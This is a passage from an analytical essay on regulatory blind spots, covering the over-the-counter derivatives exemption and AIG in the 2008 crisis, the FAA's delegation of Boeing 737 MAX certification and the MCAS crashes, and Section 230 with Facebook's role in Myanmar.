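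The opposition therefore makes more sense as a belief about markets. *Foreword* (Born, 2011) quotes Greenspan's testimony that regulating private derivatives contracts between professionals "is unnecessary", apart from the ordinary supervision of the banks and securities firms that dealt in them. He thought firms with their own money at stake would check each other more effectively than a government agency could. In 1998, the U.S. Treasury told Congress that it had agreed on compromise wording for a bill with industry participants, who had wanted broader wording. Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, presented the case to the Senate and called the release a matter of serious concern to everyone with an interest in the market (*Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*).

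In July, Born warned the House banking committee that the bill would prevent the CFTC from acting even in an emergency (Born, 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*).

### Long-Term Capital Management and the law of 2000

Two months later, Russia's default on its debts upset the markets, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse. The fund had less than $5 billion in capital but held derivatives with a notional amount of about $1.25 trillion. The ratio of 250 to 1 exaggerates its risk, for the reason given above, but the fund had still borrowed and bet far too much. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York judged that its failure would endanger the financial system and arranged a rescue by fourteen of the firms that had contracts with the fund.

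Those firms were among the most sophisticated in the world and had their own money at stake. Greenspan expected such firms to police the market, but they had let one client build up positions that threatened them all. The IMF (2000) later reported that the turbulence had surprised the authorities, and that some acknowledged they did not fully understand how quickly global markets were changing.

In September 1998, the CFTC extended the deadline for comments on its questions about over-the-counter derivatives to 13 October (CFTC, 1998). In October, Congress put a moratorium on new CFTC rules for these derivatives into a large spending bill.

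The chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, had asked the President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, to study the market. Born had left office by the time the group reported. The group's findings were unanimous, according to the record of a later Senate hearing. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed most over-the-counter derivatives from the CFTC's jurisdiction. The act also overrode state laws on gambling and "bucket shops" (businesses where people bet on prices without buying anything), which states might otherwise have applied to swaps.

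Congress created this gap deliberately. A regulator had noticed that its rules no longer fitted the market and had asked for information. Legislators held hearings, saw a near-disaster, asked for expert advice and then voted to end the regulator's authority. Dahl's complaint about nuclear policy, that citizens had left a moral choice to guardians, applies less well here, because elected representatives made the decision openly. But they relied heavily on the guardians' advice and on the financial sector, which spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis.

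But Congress chose a legal framework for the market of 2000. After the act, the market grew more than sevenfold, from roughly $95 trillion in notional amount to a peak of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Swaps on bundles of risky mortgages, which caused most of the trouble, had hardly begun when Congress voted. No one chose these changes, which happened out of sight because legislators had decided not to monitor the market.

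### AIG

Banks in the early 2000s packaged thousands of mortgages together and sold investors the right to the repayments. Investors who doubted these securities could buy credit default swaps, in which the seller promised to cover losses on them. AIG, one of the world's largest insurance companies, sold swaps on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities through a unit that did much of its business in London.

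AIG did not set money aside for these promises or hedge them, because it believed it would never have to pay. When house prices fell and the securities lost value, its customers demanded collateral, as in the example of the bank and the pension fund, and AIG ran short of cash. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve approved an $85 billion emergency loan, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion.

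The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012 and reported that the government had recovered everything it had put in, plus $22.7 billion. But taxpayers had carried an enormous risk that they never agreed to, and the profit depended on a recovery that nobody could count on in 2008.

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis. Its conclusions on AIG, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2011), say that state insurance supervisors would have stopped the company from taking such risks if the act of 2000 had not barred them from regulating the swaps. Under insurance law, AIG would have had to keep reserves, and it could not have sold protection to speculators or promised to post collateral. The commission's conclusion assumes that the states would have treated swaps as insurance and enforced the rules against a powerful company,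 but it is a plausible account of how the act mattered.

Regulators failed to see AIG's position because the act of 2000 shut some of them out and another, which still had access, was incompetent. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency set up to oversee savings banks, had authority over the whole company. It did not understand that this included the unit selling the swaps, and it lacked the skills to supervise a company of that size. AIG had chosen this regulator partly because it was weak. AIG's own senior managers did not know the terms of the contracts, so an inspector who only asked them would have learned little.

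### What regulators understood in 2008

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and other agencies "did not have a clear grasp of the financial system" they were supposed to oversee, in large part because important markets lacked transparency. Officials thought that banks had spread the risk of bad mortgages widely, but a few large institutions held much of it. In 2007 Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson assured the public that the problems with risky mortgages would stay contained. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out how Lehman's derivatives contracts would affect other firms.

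This kind of ignorance affects decisions even when no contract has failed. In March 2008, officials had to decide whether to save Bear Stearns, a smaller investment bank that took no deposits from the public. Its derivatives had a notional amount of $13.4 trillion, compared with $85 trillion for the largest American dealer. According to Fortune (2009), the Treasury did not want a rescue, but the firm seemed "too interconnected to fail". The Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy it.

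This is the clearest support so far for the third step of the chain described at the beginning, in which the people responsible can no longer see or understand what they govern. But the commission did not accept that regulators had been powerless. The SEC could have required more capital at the big investment banks. The Federal Reserve had had the power to set standards for all mortgage lenders since 1994, and its own staff had warned it about abuses. The Fed's general counsel later said the mind-set had been that "there should be no regulation" unless someone had already identified a problem. The mortgage failure is therefore closer to the fishery problem, in which officials have enough knowledge and power to act but do not.

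### The case against blaming derivatives

The six commissioners appointed by Democrats voted for the commission's main report, and the four appointed by Republicans wrote two dissents (R Street Institute, 2018). Born, one of the six, had been right in 1998, but she was also judging a dispute in which she had taken part.

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, name ten essential causes and give derivatives a minor role. Large savings from China and the oil-producing countries flowed into America and Europe and made borrowing cheap. Lenders made reckless loans, rating agencies approved them, and banks on both continents bet on house prices with too little capital. Spain, Ireland and Britain had housing bubbles of their own, and banks failed in European countries whose rules were often stricter than America's. They therefore doubt that American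 deregulation caused the crisis.

This is a strong objection to the idea that one American statute caused the crisis, but a weaker defence of derivatives, because the market was global and AIG did much of its business from London. A bank in Frankfurt could hold a contract that American regulators had no right to examine.

The three dissenters also observe that some of the bets cancelled out. Banks used credit default swaps to build "synthetic" securities, which contained no mortgages but paid out according to how other people's mortgages performed. Goldman Sachs alone created and sold more than $70 billion of them. For every investor who lost on such a bet, another won the same amount, but a gain at one firm does not help if the loser cannot pay. The dissenters themselves argue that the crisis was so severe because large, heavily indebted institutions had concentrated so much housing risk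 on their own books.

Peter Wallison, a former Reagan administration official, wrote the other dissent. He blamed government housing policy, which he said had led to 27 million risky loans, according to HousingWire. The majority replied that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage companies, had followed Wall Street into risky lending and that their loans defaulted less often than others. On derivatives, Wallison found that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps, and that it "appears to have been an outlier" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2011).

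What happened after Lehman failed partly supports his view. Estimates of what sellers of protection on Lehman's debt would owe ran as high as $400 billion. When the parties settled in October 2008, only about $5 billion changed hands, because most firms had both bought and sold protection and their debts largely cancelled out. But AIG had only sold protection. The government rescued it before it could default, so the lack of a cascade doesn't show whether its default would have brought down other firms.

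The two dissents also disagree with each other on this point. Hennessey and his colleagues count the fear of contagion, in which one firm's failure causes another's, among their ten essential causes, and they give AIG's swaps as an example. They write that by September 2008 investors knew that financial firms held large mortgage losses, but "nobody knew precisely where they lay".

The evidence suggests that derivatives helped the housing bubble grow by reassuring investors, but did not create it. They mattered more in the panic. Housing losses would have caused a serious recession anyway, but hidden contracts made it harder to tell sound firms from failing ones, and AIG's contracts made an insurance company a danger to the whole financial system. Institutional Investor had described something close to this in 1992.

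### Clearing and reporting after 2010

Congress reversed its decision of 2000 with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, twelve years after the CFTC had asked its questions. Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, complained that Congress did so without waiting for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis. Gensler (2010), who then chaired the CFTC, said in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* that derivatives played "a central role" in the crisis, and described the bill as the first comprehensive regulation of the market.

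The act requires many standard swaps to go through a clearing house, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. In the earlier example, the bank and the insurer had each bought and sold the same protection, so their positions would cancel out. Only the pension fund and the hedge fund would remain, with the clearing house between them. The clearing house would take collateral from the hedge fund on the first day and more whenever the price of protection rose. A seller like AIG could not have built up $79 billion of such promises without putting up cash along the way. But the whole market's risks are now concentrated in a few clearing houses, and the failure of one could be worse than the failure of a bank.

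Companies that use swaps to hedge ordinary business risks can avoid clearing, and so can parties to unusual contracts that no clearing house will accept. They must still report the contracts, because the act requires the details of every swap to go to a data repository, a central record that regulators can search. This reporting would have exposed the chain in the example.

The reforms did not shrink the market. According to the IMF, its notional amount was still almost $700 trillion in 2015, and most trading was still over the counter. *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess* (Michel, 2015) called for Congress to repeal the act's provisions on derivatives and clearing.

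Regulators had a right to the data but could not immediately use it to monitor the market. In 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said that the agency's staff could not find the "London Whale" in its new records. That was the nickname of a JPMorgan trader whose credit derivatives had lost the bank about $6 billion the year before. Firms had reported their trades in inconsistent formats, which made them hard for the agency's computers to read.

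Congress had also divided oversight of swaps between two agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*, the SEC received most swaps based on securities and the CFTC received the rest. The SEC therefore oversees a credit default swap on one company, while the CFTC oversees one on a broad index of companies. The CFTC's reporting rules took effect from the end of 2012, but firms did not have to start reporting under the SEC's rules until November 2021.

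Archegos Capital Management, a private firm that invested one family's fortune, collapsed in March of that year. It had used swaps with several banks to bet on a small number of shares. Each bank knew its own contracts with Archegos but not the size of the other banks' contracts. When the shares fell and Archegos could not provide more collateral, the banks lost a total of more than $10 billion. The SEC oversees swaps of this kind, but the duty to report them, which Congress had created in 2010, did not take effect until eight months after the collapse.

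American regulators now receive data on both groups of swaps. They see much less of the market abroad, because a contract between two foreign banks may be recorded only in a foreign repository, where that country's rules govern access.

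## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer

Congress had taken away American regulators' authority to examine the derivatives market, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had full authority to examine the Boeing 737 MAX and could refuse to approve it. The FAA left most of the checking to Boeing employees. When the airliner entered service in 2017, some of those employees knew things about its flight controls that the responsible FAA officials did not. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

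The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and some of its judgements are harsher than other reviewers', but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

### How the FAA approves an aircraft

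A manufacturer cannot sell a new American airliner until the FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The company must show that the design complies with the safety regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the agency delegate much of its work to qualified people outside government, including the manufacturer's own staff. The manufacturer can therefore do part of the regulator's checking itself, much as AI developers now test their own models.

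The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The engineers who know most about a new wing usually work for the company that designed it, and no agency could afford to hire a second set of them. In 2005 the FAA set up a programme that authorises whole companies and gives the agency much less say over which employees do the work. The FAA was supposed to check anything new or critical to safety itself and leave familiar, low-risk parts to the companies.

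In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. After the crashes, the agency commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found 24 engineers in the FAA office that supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey of those employees, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure".

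### A new aircraft on a certificate from 1967

In December 2010 Airbus launched a version of its A320 with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been planning to replace the 737 with a new design. In 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, prepared to order hundreds from Airbus, so Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead, which was quicker and cheaper.

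It also meant Boeing could apply to amend the 737's type certificate, which dated from 1967, instead of seeking a new one. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a significantly changed aircraft must meet the regulations in force on the date of the application. But the company can ask for exceptions by arguing that the change does not affect a particular part, that meeting the newer regulation would add little safety, or that doing so would be impractical.

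Since 1982, newly designed airliners have usually had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737's older warnings did not meet the current regulation, so Boeing asked the FAA for an exception, arguing that the cost of complying was out of proportion to the gain in safety. Boeing staff had proposed this argument in a 2012 presentation and asked for the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA granted the exception. The pilots in both crashes faced several warnings at once, and some experts think a central system might have made them less confused.

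Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous 737. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing and the FAA followed the Changed Product Rule, which worked well enough for separate changes but did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes would interact across the aircraft. The rule also did not adequately address how pilots would cope. It was based on the assumption that a modified aircraft is a familiar aircraft with some new parts. That is reasonable when the change is a new radio, but the MAX's new engines changed the way the 737 flew.

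### How MCAS worked

The original 737 sat low because passengers boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The MAX's larger engines did not fit under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This affected how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift and the aircraft starts to fall.

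In some steep manoeuvres the MAX tended to pitch up too far, and the pilot's control column went slack where the regulations required smooth resistance. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then used software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

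MCAS worked in four steps.

1. A sensor on the outside of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. If the sensor still showed a high angle a few seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
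4. To stop this for good, the pilots had to cut the electrical power to the motor that moved the stabiliser.

A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore make the software push a perfectly healthy aircraft towards the ground again and again.

Boeing accepted a single sensor because it did not class MCAS as critical to safety. It assumed that pilots, who were in effect the backup, would recognise and correct a malfunction. Federal guidance allowed them four seconds to react. Boeing already had evidence against its assumption from November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic".

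The software later became much more powerful. The first version was for fast, steep turns. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one sensor could now set off a movement about four times as large as the first version allowed.

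Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told the House committee that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA had asked about the single sensor in 2015. Another such employee questioned the repeated activation in June 2016, after a test flight, but colleagues discounted that concern.

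### What pilots and regulators did not know

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, which could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They warned in the minutes of their meeting that if they presented it as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

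On 30 March 2016, within hours of the decision to make MCAS more powerful, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, and as a result most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. The officials who approved the request learned of the redesign only after the first crash. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff had known about it, but the agency's offices communicated badly with each other. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

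An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

All of this is an example of the scattered knowledge described at the beginning. An engineer who knew about the single sensor, the redesign and the simulator test could have explained the danger of MCAS on one page.

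### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings on a flight to Jakarta, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit's spare seat. He told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or how the crew had regained control.

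The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

Two of aviation's usual safeguards were missing. MCAS had no second sensor to check the first, and the crew of flight 610 never learned about the small failure the day before. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and better maintenance might have prevented the first crash. But sensors do fail, and Boeing had designed MCAS so that one failed sensor could bring down an airliner.

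### Why nobody grounded the aircraft after the first crash

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash. It told pilots how to respond if the nose pitched down unexpectedly. An early draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA removed the reference. The institutional lag before this binding directive was very short, but the aircraft kept flying with the same fault.

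The FAA then estimated the remaining risk, finishing its analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the agency expected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody corrected the fault, assuming an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House committee puts the predicted deaths at more than 2,900.

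The estimate may have reassured officials about the next few months, even though it sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground the fleet. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the estimate works out at about one crash for every 9,400 years of service by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 were in service, so the chance of a crash in the following three months would have been only about 1%. Boeing was already working on new software.

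The second crash came three months later. The estimate was probably much too low, though the timing might have been terrible luck. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, however, reports that an FAA spokesman said such analyses tend to overstate the risk.

The FAA could have grounded the American fleet at any time. Foreign regulators could have closed their airspace to the aircraft, airlines could have stopped flying it, and Boeing could have asked them to. The FAA said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. A year later its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told committee staff he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

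After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada acted before the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval, and the FAA had largely relied on Boeing, but it was still useful that several authorities had the power to stop the aircraft from flying.

### Concealment or outdated rules

The main rival explanation is that the rules were adequate and Boeing hid the facts from the people who enforced them. There is good evidence for it. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports the international panel's finding that Boeing did not adequately brief regulators about MCAS. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. (A jury later acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

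But much of Boeing's silence was legal. No regulation required the company to report the ten-second simulator test, or required the employees acting for the FAA to pass on their colleagues' warnings. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification complied with the regulations. If they were right, the regulations were at fault, because they allowed a company to withhold a vital fact about a new flight control system.

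Concealment was only one reason for the FAA's ignorance. The panel found that the agency had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft, according to Insurance Journal. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA's "limited involvement" left it unable to assess MCAS properly. Concealment also cannot explain why the FAA let the aircraft fly after November 2018, when it knew about MCAS.

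Some of the rules were old. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, observed that the guidance on safety assessments dated from 1988 and that researchers had since developed better ways to test how pilots respond to failures. But the large-scale delegation was recent and deliberate. In 2012 Congress asked the FAA to improve its certification process, and the agency responded in part by delegating more. In February 2017 unions representing the FAA's engineers and inspectors warned that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly.

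There are also signs of the fishery problem. FAA managers overruled their own experts on rudder cable protection for the MAX and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787.

Pilots had never heard of MCAS, and concealment seems the best explanation. Delegation and old assumptions about pilots do more to explain why its dependence on one sensor was not caught. Better rules could plausibly have prevented both crashes. If Boeing had been required to report the simulator result and the redesign, FAA engineers would have had strong reasons to demand a second sensor.

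### The safety record of delegated certification

Delegation cannot be as dangerous as the MAX makes it look, because flying had become very safe under it. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective. FAA chief Stephen Dickson told Congress that "the system is not broken", according to ProgramBusiness.

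This is strong evidence that delegation can work, but weaker evidence for the version that the FAA introduced in 2005 and fully implemented in 2009. Most of the aircraft that American airlines flew in those years had designs that the FAA had approved earlier, when it had more say over the people acting for it. Boeing developed both the 787 and the 737 MAX under the newer programme. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after two battery fires, and the MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Two aircraft are too few to condemn the programme, but the good years are also little evidence in its favour. The American figures also leave out both MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

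### The 2020 reform law and the return of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 26 months after the first crash. The act still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but companies must now give the agency safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and a supervisor who interferes with them can face a fine. The FAA must also review a company's assumptions about pilots before delegating work on a critical design feature.

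The FAA had let the MAX fly again a month earlier. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues to resolve. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading, and pilots must train in a simulator.

The law also set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern alerting system. Two more versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and in 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

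On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place, and that nobody had recorded the removal. This was a manufacturing failure that better scrutiny of the design would not have prevented. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

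The FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day, much faster than in 2019, and later limited production to 38 a month. The next month, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported on the Boeing employees who act for the FAA. It found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still do so.

In 2025 the FAA began to return work to Boeing. It renewed the company's authorisation to carry out certification work on its behalf for three years from June. In September it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual MAX aircraft, a task it had taken away in 2019. Boeing and the FAA issue the certificates in alternate weeks. In October the FAA raised the MAX production limit to 42 a month.

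Also in September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-panel accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the agency to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the colleague had judged that the plane did not meet the standards.

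## Social media under a law of 1996

Damage to democracy from social media is much harder to establish than the harm the 737 MAX did, and the evidence is mixed. The main American law on social media dates from 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. It protects websites from lawsuits over what their users write, and most courts have applied it to feeds in which software chooses the posts each person sees.

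### The bulletin-board disputes

In the early 1990s, online services such as CompuServe and Prodigy ran bulletin boards where subscribers could post messages. American courts held a newspaper responsible for any libel it printed, but held a bookshop responsible only if it knew, or should have known, about a libel in a book it sold. In 1991 a federal judge treated CompuServe like a bookshop because it did not review messages before they appeared. Prodigy presented itself as a family service and used moderators and filtering software. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy after an anonymous user accused the firm of fraud. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had moderated its boards.

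The two rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the threat of lawsuits could also have pushed companies to supervise their users aggressively. In response to the rulings, Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under its core clause, quoted in Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*, no provider "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. Another clause protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

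If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the company is still responsible for what it writes itself. Its legal protection also does not cover federal crimes or copyright claims.

Congress mainly wanted companies to remove more offensive material. The official heading, in govinfo's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, doesn't mention free speech. But in 1997 a federal appeals court held that the law protected America Online even though a victim had told the company that a prankster was posting false messages about him. This gave online companies more protection than a bookshop, which can be held liable for selling a book it knows is libelous.

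### Ranked feeds in court

On a bulletin board, everyone saw the same messages. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and later began to rank the posts in it. The software predicts how likely a user is to click on, comment on or share each available post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Someone who often comments on angry posts about immigration will probably see more of them, even if they comment only to disagree.

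Congress had thought about software that selects content in 1996, though it did not have these feeds in mind. The statute's definitions, reproduced in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017), include tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". In 2023 Cox and Wyden told the Supreme Court that modern recommendation systems were descendants of the curation they had meant to protect. They seem to have expected originally that a company would choose among its users' posts mainly to remove the bad ones. They did not foresee companies that earn money by predicting which posts will hold each user's attention.

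Courts at first extended Section 230's protection to algorithmic feeds. In 2019 one federal appeals court held that the law protected Facebook's algorithms even if they had suggested content from Hamas, and another held that it protected a site's group recommendations and notifications, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but decided the case on other grounds.

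The appeals court in Philadelphia broke with this approach in 2024. A ten-year-old girl had died after trying a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own speech, which the constitution protects. The Philadelphia judges reasoned that if the selection was TikTok's own speech, it could not also be information supplied by someone else, so Section 230 did not apply. Another appeals court disagreed in 2025, in a suit over a mass shooter whom Facebook's recommendations had allegedly radicalised. Mondaq reports that the court called the law's reach "a question for Congress, not for judges".

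Plaintiffs have had more success attacking a product's design than the posts on it. In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico held large platforms liable for harm from social media addiction, according to Fink (2026), in *Mixed Signals On The Free Flow Of Information Online*. In April, the highest court of Massachusetts unanimously let the state's suit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, proceed, according to Mondaq's *Commonwealth v. Meta*. In August, a federal judge refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for children. Meta also agreed that month to pay almost $16.7 billion to settle a suit by most American states, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

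On 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. This procedural ruling may matter as much as any of these. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, object that the law's main benefit was to end baseless cases early, before the legal costs ruined a small website. They have a point, but a plaintiff can usually demand a company's internal documents only if the case survives the first attempt to dismiss it. Two decades of quick dismissals therefore also limited what courts and the public could learn about how the feeds worked.

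Congress has narrowed Section 230's protection once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. Narrowing it further would do little about the political content of feeds, because most partisan abuse and most political falsehoods are lawful in the United States. A voter who thinks a feed has made the country angrier would have no case even without Section 230. The statute's age therefore explains harms such as injuries to children and libel better than it explains the state of American democracy.

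### Myanmar

One of the gravest accusations against a social network comes from Myanmar. Under military rule, a SIM card cost hundreds of dollars, and in 2011 only about 1% of people used the internet. In 2014 two foreign phone companies entered the market, and the price of a SIM card fell to about $1.50. Shops sold phones with Facebook already installed, and some operators charged nothing for the data it used. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 53 million people were on Facebook, and many used no other part of the internet.

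The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar, had suffered persecution for decades. Buddhist nationalists now used Facebook to describe them as animals and to call for their murder. In July 2014 a well-known monk spread a false report online that Muslims in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist woman, and two people died in the riots that followed.

Researchers and local activists had been warning Facebook since 2013, some of them in person at its headquarters. Yet a Reuters investigation found that in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. Its software could not make up for the shortage. Many phones in Myanmar stored text in a local encoding instead of the international standard, so the same word could reach Facebook as two different strings of characters, and a program that recognised one could miss the other. Facebook's translation tool translated a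 call to kill Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

Facebook could see which posts spread, how fast and to whom, but could not tell what most of them meant. It also did not know that soldiers ran some popular pages disguised as fan pages for singers and celebrities. The activists understood the posts but could not see how far they travelled. Here too, knowledge was scattered, and Facebook could have brought much of it together by hiring more Burmese speakers and listening to the people who were warning it.

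In August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked police posts. The army responded with a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council estimated that at least 10,000 people died, and in August 2018 it called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response as "slow and ineffective".

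The UN mission asked for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts had led to real attacks, but did not conclude that Facebook had caused the violence. It regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar, which left its inquiry into genocide without data it needed.

On the day the mission presented its findings, Facebook removed accounts and pages linked to the army, including those of its commander-in-chief. Almost 12 million people had followed the removed accounts and pages. In November 2018 the company published an assessment it had commissioned, and admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform "to foment division and incite offline violence".

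Earlier violence is a good reason not to put too much of the blame on Facebook. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, violence between Buddhists and Muslims in the same region forced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, from their homes. The army did not need Facebook to organise a campaign in 2017 either. Facebook probably helped the army win public support, perhaps a great deal, but nobody outside the company has had the data to measure this.

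Facebook could have removed the posts at any time. The people in danger could detect the problem and complain, but they could not stop it. The state could block the whole site, as it did briefly in Mandalay, but its army was one of the main sources of the propaganda. Rohingya plaintiffs later sued Meta in the United States. In 2026 the appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 barred their claims, because their theory of harm depended on what other people had posted. Judges wrote in two concurring opinions that the Philadelphia court had read the law correctly.

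### Experiments on feeds

Myanmar is one country with no comparison group. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to change how they use a platform, so any later difference between them and the other participants is probably due to the change.

The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2018. They first asked 2,743 users how much money they would need to do this. From those willing to leave for less than $102, they randomly chose a group to deactivate their accounts and compared it with the rest. The people who left became less polarised on political issues by 0.16 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 44th. They also knew less about the news. Their dislike of the other party's supporters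 (affective polarisation) did not clearly change.

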